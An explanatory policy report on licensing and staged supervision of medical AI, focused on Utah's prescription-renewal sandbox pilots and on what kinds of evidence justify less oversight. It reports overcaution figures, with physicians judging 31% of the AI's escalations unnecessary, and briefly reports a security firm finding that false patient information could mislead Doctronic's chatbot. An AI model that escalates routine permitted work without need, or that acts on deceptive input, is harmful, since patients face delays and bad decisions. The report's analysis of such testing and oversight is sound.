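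*A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, 2025), published in the Lancet, makes a related proposal to certify systems that can do many kinds of medical work. Bressman and his co-authors find that breadth hard to fit under a device label. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard also want certification examinations, residency-style supervision and repeated recertification, according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). The two suggest that either FDA or a new public-private review board could certify tools. Google develops such AI, so it has an interest in how strict the certification would be.

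FDA's August 2026 discussion paper takes up part of this idea. It considers a "competency assessment" loosely based on the training of physicians. A tool would first be tested on its clinical knowledge, analysis, communication, safety behaviour and ability to handle different populations. Its maker would then confirm the results on real or realistic cases. One option is shadow deployment, in which the tool runs alongside clinicians on live cases without affecting care. The tool might have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician. Lenz remarks that these two steps are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. A maker could therefore do this testing without a change to the law. However, FDA's version doesn't define how a tool would move from supervised to unsupervised work.

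Some conservative policy groups want states to license AI instead. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would issue separate licences for informational and autonomous services and sort conditions into risk tiers. It also says regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners.

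### How the stages compare

The April 2026 framework by Zabolotnii and colleagues has three levels and is more cautious than the licensing proposals.

At Level 1, the AI compares the output of a conventional rule-based program with the patient's record and raises an alert if anything doesn't fit, but it takes no action. The nearest human equivalent is a medical student who follows the ward round and may speak up. The practice agreements and licences have no such level because they begin with a tool that already makes or proposes decisions.

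At Level 2, the AI recommends, sets priorities and helps prepare messages to clinicians, and a person reviews everything it produces. This level is close to the supervisory model of 2022 and to the supervised period in the licensing plans.

At Level 3, the highest level, the AI may act directly, but only in clearly defined uses and under continued supervision. This resembles a collaborative protocol.

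| Scheme | Closest supervision | Middle | Lightest supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical residency | Senior doctor watches | Senior doctor is available, or reviews the work afterwards | Independent practice after training |
| Practice agreements (2022) | Physician approves every decision | Physician chooses how much to check | No physician oversight |
| AI licence (2025) | Supervised pilot in accredited health systems | Restricted licence with a supervising clinician | More autonomy for lower-risk functions, with yearly retesting |
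| Federal licence (2026) | Clinicians review cases during a trial period | Licence for a limited scope | Autonomous work within the licensed scope |
| Staged autonomy (2026) | AI raises alerts but does not act | Clinician reviews every output | AI acts within set limits, under supervision |

To move up from Level 1, a system needs "sufficient" confirmation that it is reliable, and to reach Level 3 it needs "convincing" evidence of safe and stable behaviour. The framework lists measurements that could define these terms, including the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, the gap between the system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and the share of its actions that stay within its permitted limits. It leaves the acceptable values to later research.

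Noticing a missing blood test is a different task from choosing a treatment. The first gate would therefore be a better test if the system also drafted treatment recommendations at Level 1 that nobody acted on, and clinicians compared them with the decisions they had already made.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus applies the same principle to AI agents in general. It also recommends that the amount of human intervention depend on an action's risk and reversibility.

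### Where software differs from a clinician

A medical licence covers one person. A doctor's blind spot endangers that doctor's patients, but most colleagues won't share it, whereas every copy of a program will. Suppose a tool wrongly approves a combination of drugs that appears in one of every 2,000 renewal requests. A doctor with the same blind spot who handles 40 requests a day would make the mistake about once every 50 working days. A tool that handles 100,000 requests a day nationwide would make it about 50 times on the first day. A software licence should therefore probably limit how many patients the tool may treat at each stage, which human licensing has little need to do.

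Copying also makes it easier to collect evidence. If 100 doctors each renew 50 prescriptions, a regulator has 100 short records, but if 100 copies of the same program do so, the regulator has one record of 5,000 cases. A single correction can also fix a mistake in every copy. The cases still have to resemble those the tool will handle later. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting sepsis, as a warning that good results from a vendor don't guarantee good results in another hospital's patients. A tool that was tested under supervision in large teaching hospitals might do worse in the rural clinic of Bergman's example.

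A second difference is that doctors have general training. An examination can sample a small part of medicine because a person who answers those questions well has usually learned much else, including when to ask for help. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, doubts that the same holds for software. He describes a "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another, and he wants tests designed for AI rather than adapted from examinations for doctors (Medscape article, which appears on a blog as Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?*, 2026). *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) makes the related point that correct answers in intensive care are no substitute for judgement at the bedside and responsibility for the result. Residency, in which supervisors judge a trainee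 task by task, is thus a better model for AI than the licensing examination, because those judgements assume nothing about work that the supervisor hasn't seen.

Software can also change overnight. Periodic recertification is reasonable for doctors because their skills usually change slowly, but if a developer updates its model every month, a yearly test could miss eleven versions out of twelve. The change may not come from the company that holds the licence. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model, which another company often supplies. Under the 2022 framework, FDA would reconsider a tool's oversight level only if an update both went beyond the changes it had agreed in advance and gave the tool a new intended use. An update that made the tool worse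 at its existing job would not trigger this review, and someone would have to notice the harm and complain. It would be safer to tie the licence to a version and repeat at least the basic tests after each update.

The word "residency" is also misleading because residents learn from how their patients fare, whereas *Position* finds that the training of medical AI includes almost no real treatment outcomes. The regulator would learn something about the model from a supervised period, but the model would not improve unless the developer trained it further on the cases. That training would produce a new version, and the record meant to justify lighter supervision would cover only the old one. A developer could keep the version fixed until it qualified for lighter supervision, or accept that each round of training requires some retesting.

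### The journal's editorial and the proposers' answers

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) discuss the 2025 proposal in an accompanying JAMA Internal Medicine editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call the plan a clever thought experiment and welcome its flexibility. They agree that generative AI can make mistakes much as people do, through missing knowledge or poor judgement. But they think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, and they raise three problems with licensing the rest. First, someone must still examine each model for its particular dangers before release, which probably requires a central regulator. Second, it is unclear who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and the harm they cause. Third, medical boards know how to license people, but a board for AI would need expertise that may be hard to assemble.

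The proposal at least partly answers each. It would let FDA keep its role before release, assign liability according to autonomy, and create specialised boards so that existing ones would not have to judge software alone. Bergman and his co-authors go further on expertise, proposing a dedicated office, a source of money, and benchmarks that specialty boards and accreditors would help to set. Bressman has said that such an office or FDA itself could do the job. None of this proves that a government body could recruit enough people who understand both medicine and AI, or that it could keep up with the developers.

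Bressman told Medscape that the plan is an alternative to current FDA pathways rather than a step-by-step guide, and that many details remain open. Bressman suggested that the most important part may be stronger oversight after release, which is "not the strength of the FDA".

However, disciplining a model after release would be harder than disciplining a doctor. When a medical board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. If a board suspended a model that a thousand clinics relied on, they would all lose it on the same day, and those with the fewest doctors would be least able to cope. A board might therefore hesitate to act, even with good evidence of harm. Milder options would include probation, extra guardrails and letting each hospital switch off a single function. But a clinic that may have to return to full human review needs to keep enough clinicians to do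 it.

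## How does Utah's staged programme work, and what has it shown?

The licensing plans are still proposals, but Utah already runs a staged scheme. Since the winter of 2025–26, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI made by Doctronic. The scheme starts with a physician approving each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and the state intends physicians to check fewer renewals as evidence builds up. By October 2026, the state had approved four more clinical pilots, including one in which AI chooses a patient's first treatment.

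### Suspending the rules for one product

Utah normally lets only licensed practitioners authorise a prescription renewal. The state suspends particular rules for one company's product for a limited time, leaving the law unchanged for everyone else. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created this system, usually called a sandbox. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each agreement, and the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Doctronic that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

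To enter Utah's programme, a company must have the skill and money to run the test and a workable plan for monitoring its risks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*. The likely benefits to consumers must outweigh the risks, and the size and length of the test must be proportionate to the risks. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the company also supplies a demonstration version that officials can test and attack before any agreement is signed.

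An agreement's first term lasts at most 12 months. The law lets the office grant two one-year extensions, although Doctronic's agreement allows only one. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. A company therefore cannot gain a permanent right to operate, even with an excellent record, unless the legislature changes the law. The office regards the pilots mainly as a way to collect evidence for such changes.

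In Doctronic's agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, the division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful practice. It also relaxes some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to keep a medical record for each patient. It will not enforce unprofessional-conduct rules against clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if they have no direct contact with the patient.

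That last promise matters because every prescription in the pilots is issued under a licensed physician's name. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), the office assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement. Patients can still sue, and the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. The agreement does not change federal law.

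### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Doctronic itself proposed the safety rules in the agreement, and the state attached them to the contract and made them binding. The rules apply to Utah residents who already have a prescription from a licensed clinician.

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Before going further, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how their data will be used and how to complain to the state. The AI reads the label, checks that the name matches the patient's, and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician takes over.

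The AI then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and any laboratory tests that the drug requires. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or by video.

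The man in the invented example could have used this service, because it permits both lisinopril and spironolactone. The Surescripts record might have shown which water pill he took. But the agreement describes the lookup as a way to find a newer prescription and doesn't specify whether the AI must also use it to complete the list of the patient's other drugs.

The formulary, or list of permitted drugs, originally had 192 entries. It runs from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. It leaves out warfarin, lithium and insulin, which need frequent tests or dose changes. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company had left out all injectable drugs for safety. A mistaken renewal could still do far more harm with some drugs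 on the list than with others.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. The AI must escalate a case if the information conflicts, the patient may have a complication, or the case is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't state them, so an outsider couldn't use it to tell whether the AI should have escalated a particular case as too complex.

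### Three phases without pass marks

Doctronic's agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

In the first two phases, the physicians judge whether each decision was clinically appropriate. They also judge how well the AI took the medication history, screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. Checking these steps is useful because an AI can reach the right decision despite missing something that would matter in another case.

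The agreement sets no pass mark for any of its "benchmarks". In the first phase, these are the share of requests that the AI approves, how often the AI and physicians agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. The agreement also sets no maximum number of dangerous errors. Read literally, it would let the tool move to the second phase after 250 patients, however it had performed.

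Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. A high approval rate could mean that the AI handles most requests well or that it approves too many. The third phase adds measures of patient satisfaction and speed, but patients may be satisfied with a fast renewal that is unsafe.

Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials matter because wrongly accepting a renewal and wrongly denying one do different harm. The company also sends excerpts from a random sample of cases, along with complaints and any harm to patients it learns of. Doctronic's agreement with Utah sets no special deadline for reporting serious injuries, and the company may never learn of an injury if the patient goes to hospital without telling it.

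If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if no adequate plan follows. The office could also impose extra safeguards, including a return to full review, but it did not commit in advance to doing so after any particular event.

### Results from the first phase

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

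| What the AI did | Cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| Passed the case to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87, finding the AI too cautious |

Overall, the first reviewer agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. The disagreements about caution are less worrying, since they cause delay and inconvenience. The 65 renewals about which a physician wanted to know more are the ones to examine for danger.

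A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought that the first had asked for more than was necessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favour because only cases in which the first physician had objected got a second review, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. To correct for this, Doctronic would also need second opinions on a random sample of the renewals that the first physician accepted.

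Utah officials told the medical board in slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If true, that would be good evidence, because no tool can agree with every physician when physicians disagree among themselves. But testing the claim requires two physicians to judge the same ordinary cases independently, because second opinions on disputed cases cannot show how often physicians usually disagree.

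The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. At launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's figure of a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans, but that figure came from a study of urgent-care cases, not renewals.

A disagreement does not necessarily mean a patient was in danger. In an update about three months after launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements with a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These results are reassuring about the service as patients then used it, with a physician approving every renewal, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened without the physician.

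Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help the 87 patients in every 1,000 who waited for an unnecessary review. The office, however, welcomed overcaution in a new system and hoped to reduce it only in the long term. Waiting seems right, because a less cautious AI would start approving borderline cases that the present version sends to a physician, and the existing record of approvals would contain few cases like them.

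The office wrote that it did "not yet have robust evidence" of benefits. It had heard that patients liked the multilingual service, constant availability and immediate feedback, and that some pharmacists found the service convenient. The office and Doctronic had agreed to focus on safety first and collect data on economic and health outcomes later. This order protects patients, but until those data are collected, the case for the pilot depends on expected benefits.

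Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. To show that Doctronic reduces the problem, the state would need to find that Doctronic's patients go fewer days without medicine than similar patients at ordinary clinics. The satisfaction scores and processing times in the agreement don't measure this.

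### Information that neither the AI nor the reviewer has

A physician who reviews an AI's decision usually works from what the AI collected, so both may approve a renewal because they lack the same fact. A critic of the pilot, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), said that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. If the patient doesn't know that his pressure has risen, the AI and the physician can agree to renew a treatment that has stopped working.

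In a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians similarly argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a disease is getting worse or that a drug is causing complications. The college accepts that physicians were reviewing the AI's decisions at the time, but it is concerned that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool would be safe for independent use across a varied population.

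The same objection applies to renewals that clinicians sign without seeing the patient. In May, the office considered whether to require access to the health records of the patient's usual clinic, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of such access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The State of Utah's slides later listed improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

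Better records would expose some errors that agreement rates miss, such as overlooking a kidney test that the patient has forgotten, but they would not help if nobody has taken the patient's blood pressure. For drugs that need a recent measurement, it would be safer to bar the AI from renewing the prescription when the patient has no reading from the past few months.

### The outside security test

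Agreement rates mostly reflect patients who answer honestly, but a public service will also attract people who try to manipulate it. In January 2026 the security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot and found that false information could mislead it, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026).

The office acknowledged an outside report of weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The identity and prescription checks also limit what a dishonest user can gain. During the pilot's first phase, a physician also reviewed the chatbot's prescriptions before they went to the pharmacy.

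Such weaknesses become more dangerous when that physician reads the file only afterwards, or not at all. Reviewing another thousand cases from honest patients would do little to find them. The requirements for reducing supervision should therefore include a separate security test by people trying to make the tool fail, and the company should repeat it after each significant software change.

### The medical board's call for suspension

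On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical assessment, and objected that nobody had consulted the board. Members learned of the agreement only after the service was running. Their letter even dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, the day of the public announcement, although officials had signed it in October.

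The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Mark Steinagel, head of the division, and Zach Boyd, head of the AI office, replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

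Their answer is convincing for the first phase, because a suspension in April would have protected patients only from renewals that a physician had already approved. But the answer doesn't address the board's clinical objection, because in the later phases no clinician would assess the patient before the renewal took effect. If the board had asked the state to keep the pilot in its first phase until the two sides agreed on a standard, the state would have found it harder to refuse.

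The dispute changed how the state handles new clinical proposals. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with the board, and proposals now go to that group before approval. The office acknowledges in its FAQ that the board is well placed to notice where supervision of a pilot is weak. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors elsewhere were still wary of the programme in July.

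### Later gates with numbers

The state has since tightened its rules for Doctronic. According to the office, the pilot could originally advance after filling 250 prescriptions in total. Now a group of medicines can advance only after the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move. The office also removed two drugs from the pilot: butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache remedies, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

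The grouping fixes a serious weakness in the old rule, under which 250 renewals of vitamins and allergy tablets could have opened the second phase for apixaban. The formulary lists its drugs in nine classes, and if the new groups follow these, moving the whole list to the second phase would take 2,250 prescriptions rather than 250. But a group can still mix lower-risk and dangerous drugs. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, so that group could qualify largely on aspirin renewals.

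The programme also now counts prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement counted patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back for a second or third prescription. The 250 prescriptions in a group could therefore come from far fewer than 250 people, and several prescriptions for one person provide less evidence of how the AI handles different patients than prescriptions for several people would.

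Utah set numerical thresholds from the start for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, before it can move to retrospective review. Over the next 1,000 requests, they must agree with more than 99%, which allows at most nine. The AI must also pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. It may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

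ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that three more pilots followed in October 2026. August AI handles prescription refills, and Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes the first treatment. Expect Fitness offers pelvic floor assessments and physical therapy exercises, including for women who have recently given birth. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) notes that these programmes could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

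Nolla and Expect Fitness assess new problems rather than continue existing treatments, and the office has published stricter rules for them than those in Doctronic's agreement. A pilot may apply for retrospective review only after at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases".

The company has to report a severe injury, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's autonomous work and returns the pilot to full physician review. Outside auditors also examine decision logs and test the safeguards, so the state doesn't have to rely on the company's figures.

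| Pilot | First stage | Gate | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | Physician approves renewals for 250 patients | No pass mark | 1,000 patients reviewed afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Doctronic, as amended | Physician approves 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | State approval for each group | As above |
| Legion Health | Physician approves 250 requests | More than 98% agreement | 1,000 requests reviewed afterwards, with more than 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
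| Nolla and Expect Fitness, under the state's published rules | Two physicians approve every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly retrospective review, then monthly audits of at least 10% |

Nolla's AI may treat only adults and prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne. Patients can ask for a free video consultation with a physician at any hour. The wrong cream may irritate the skin or delay better treatment, but will rarely cause lasting injury.

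The number of physicians affects what an agreement rate means. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's pilot has three stages of physician review. In the first, the office requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription, so either can block it. Doctronic's 97% figure, by contrast, counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepts it. Doctronic would pass a 95% gate on the 97% figure but fail it on the 91% figure, and it would miss Legion's gate on both. A gate is therefore incomplete unless the pilot's agreement also specifies who reviews the cases and how to count a split opinion.

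Oddly, acne creams have stricter written rules than blood thinners. One justification is that Nolla's AI makes the diagnosis, while Doctronic's continues a treatment that a clinician chose. Another possible explanation is that the state wrote Doctronic's agreement first and learned from it. If so, the state should add the later standards to Doctronic's agreement, with the strictest gates for drugs such as apixaban.

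Under the agreement, the office's director can easily make such changes by amending Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The director could use the same power to widen the pilot. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes once the system has proved safe. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company greatly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Requiring each new group of drugs to begin under pre-release review would reduce that risk.

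### The end of Doctronic's first year

Doctronic was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot had therefore not yet tested retrospective review or sampled audits, the parts of the plan that would save physicians' time. In early October the state announced it was bringing in outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Future clinical proposals will also have to pass the evaluators' review.

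The first term of the agreement ran until October 2026. Doctronic could request an extension of up to 12 months if it asked at least 30 days before the term ended. In late October the office's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision, not an automatic renewal. The Utah Legislature requires the office to report its findings and pilot results to lawmakers each year before 30 November.

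Even with an extension, the agreement as signed would end by October 2027. If Doctronic spent its whole first year under full review, it would have one year left for the retrospective review of 1,000 patients and the sampled audits that follow. Harm that appears only after several renewals, such as slow kidney damage, might not show up in that time.

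## What kinds of evidence could justify less supervision?

Utah decides when to relax supervision mainly by how often physicians agree with the AI. Agreement is one of the weaker kinds of evidence by medicine's own standards for treatments, and regulators could ask for several other kinds.

### How medicine grades evidence

Many organisations that write medical guidelines, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome that matters to patients, such as stroke, a panel rates its certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happened, usually starts at low, because the patients who received the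 treatment may already have differed from those who did not.

The panel then lowers the rating if it finds any of five problems:

- Risk of bias: the way researchers ran the study favours one result.
- Inconsistency: similar studies reach different results and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatment or outcome in the study differ from those the panel is asking about.
- Imprecision: the study had too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
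- Publication bias: researchers probably left unfavourable studies unpublished.

A very large effect can raise the rating of observational evidence. A well-run study of a diagnostic test's accuracy can start with a high rating, but only as evidence about accuracy. The rating often drops if the panel wants to know whether the test makes patients healthier, because a correct diagnosis helps only when better treatment follows.

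GRADE is a system for rating the evidence for treatments and tests, not for setting how closely to supervise them. It can still help a regulator who asks whether a tool, acting alone, harms patients no more than the care they would otherwise get. The most common problem is then indirect evidence. A tool may have excellent results on invented patients, in another hospital, or with a clinician correcting it, and each of these differences from the proposed use lowers the rating. A low rating means that u, the highest plausible error rate in the first section's inequality, stays high, but it does not mean that the tool is dangerous.

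The main kinds of evidence for a medical AI tool run roughly from weak to strong:

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What remains unknown about unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Examination scores | The tool knows the medicine in the questions | Whether it collects the right facts and acts well on them |
| Simulated cases | It can work through a case by itself | How it copes with real patients |
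| Retrospective agreement | Its decisions on real cases resemble those of clinicians | Whether the tool or the clinicians were right |
| Silent running | It performs well on live cases at this site | What happens when patients act on its decisions |
| Prospective accuracy trial | How often it errs, judged against an independent standard | Whether patients end up healthier |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do as well as under ordinary care | Very rare harms, other sites and later versions |

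A badly run trial can be worth less than a careful silent test, so the order is only a starting point.

### Examinations and simulated cases

An AI tool that fails an exam in its own subject shouldn't treat patients unsupervised, but passing is only weak evidence that it can do so safely. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes RxQA, a 600-question test about medicines. On the harder questions, Google's AMIE system scored 58% and primary care physicians scored 48%, even though the physicians could look things up, but AMIE still got more than two in five wrong. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, notes that models' scores on knowledge tests correlate only moderately with the safety of their recommendations, and that a model with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do badly when new information conflicts with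 its first impression.

Simulated cases are harder because the tool has to find the facts. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on such cases and published the results in Science on 22 October 2026. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

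*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The AI or physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If asked for a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. A third model marks the final diagnosis, accepting small errors that would leave the treatment largely unchanged.

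Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

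The emergency result is more useful for judging everyday care. The 2025 version used only the journal's cases, and none of those patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often the system would find disease in people who had none. Both versions also compared the system with physicians working alone, who in practice would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist.

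The study does show that an AI can choose its own questions and tests without a clinician's help, which an autonomous tool has to do. But the gatekeeper is an ideal patient who answers in clinical language, while a real patient might call spironolactone just "a water pill". The simulation also ends with a diagnosis, so it doesn't test treatment, which can be harder. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test with 254 synthetic cases, one AI doctor got the diagnosis right in 91% of cases and the treatment right in 54%.

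Other studies use actors as patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists one from 2026 in which a Google system and 21 primary care physicians managed 100 scenarios, each over several visits. The AI's plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%. But the physicians had to type to the actors in an unfamiliar chat window. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared a different AI with physicians in telehealth encounters, 30 for each. The physicians matched or beat the AI on every measure, and their management plans scored 90% to the AI's 82%. The two studies used different systems, so they don't establish whether AI or physicians are better, but the way people have to communicate may affect the results.

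Most of these tests measure whether the answer is right, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm the wrong answers could do. It used 100 real cases in which a generalist had written to a specialist for advice, and specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the AI system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

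More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. This matters for unsupervised tools because hard stops mainly prevent harmful actions, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, and can't make a tool order a test it has missed.

### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care visits

Retrospective agreement studies use real patients. Doctronic, the company in Utah's first pilot, ran one before the pilot began, and the 99% figure it cited at launch comes from that study. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive urgent-care video visits from the first week of March 2025. In each, the patient first had a text conversation with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote another note.

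A language model compared the AI's note with the clinician's for each visit. Their top diagnoses matched in 81% of visits, and their treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. A physician then read 97 cases in which the top diagnoses had not matched (two more than the 81% figure implies). The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In another 36 the diagnoses were actually the same, and the remaining 17 were too unclear to judge.

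The clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient, so they may have followed it. In the paper's sample notes, clinicians repeatedly wrote "See intake" where a history would normally go, which suggests that they relied partly on information the AI had collected. The physician who read the disputed cases could soon tell from their style which notes came from the AI. All the authors own shares in Doctronic.

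Plans rated "compatible" can also differ considerably. In one sample case, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. The AI listed a viral infection first and strep throat third, and recommended a strep test, with amoxicillin if it was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, which the AI's note doesn't mention, and decided to treat for strep. The language model counted the plans as matching. Testing first is defensible, but the woman would have received different care that day. An AI can match almost any clinician by listing several possibilities, but it would have to choose one of them to prescribe treatment.

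Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement rather than accuracy and did not follow up the patients. Their conclusion that Doctronic can assess patients "autonomously and safely" goes well beyond that evidence. Under GRADE, an observational study like this would start as low-certainty evidence. A panel asking whether Doctronic can safely renew prescriptions alone would probably lower the rating to very low, because the clinicians had seen the AI's note and the visits were for new complaints rather than renewals.

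### Why agreement says little about safety

Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect measure of a tool's safety because clinicians make mistakes too. Suppose a clinician decides correctly on 92 of 100 prescription renewals and a tool decides correctly on all of them. If they judge the cases separately, they will agree on 92, and the tool would fail a test that required 95% agreement. A tool that copied all the clinician's decisions, including the eight mistakes, would pass with 100%.

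Hayat and colleagues summarise an earlier study of a system from the company K Health, used in 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. The AI and the clinicians agreed in only 56.8% of cases, too few for the system to have passed any of Utah's gates. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%.

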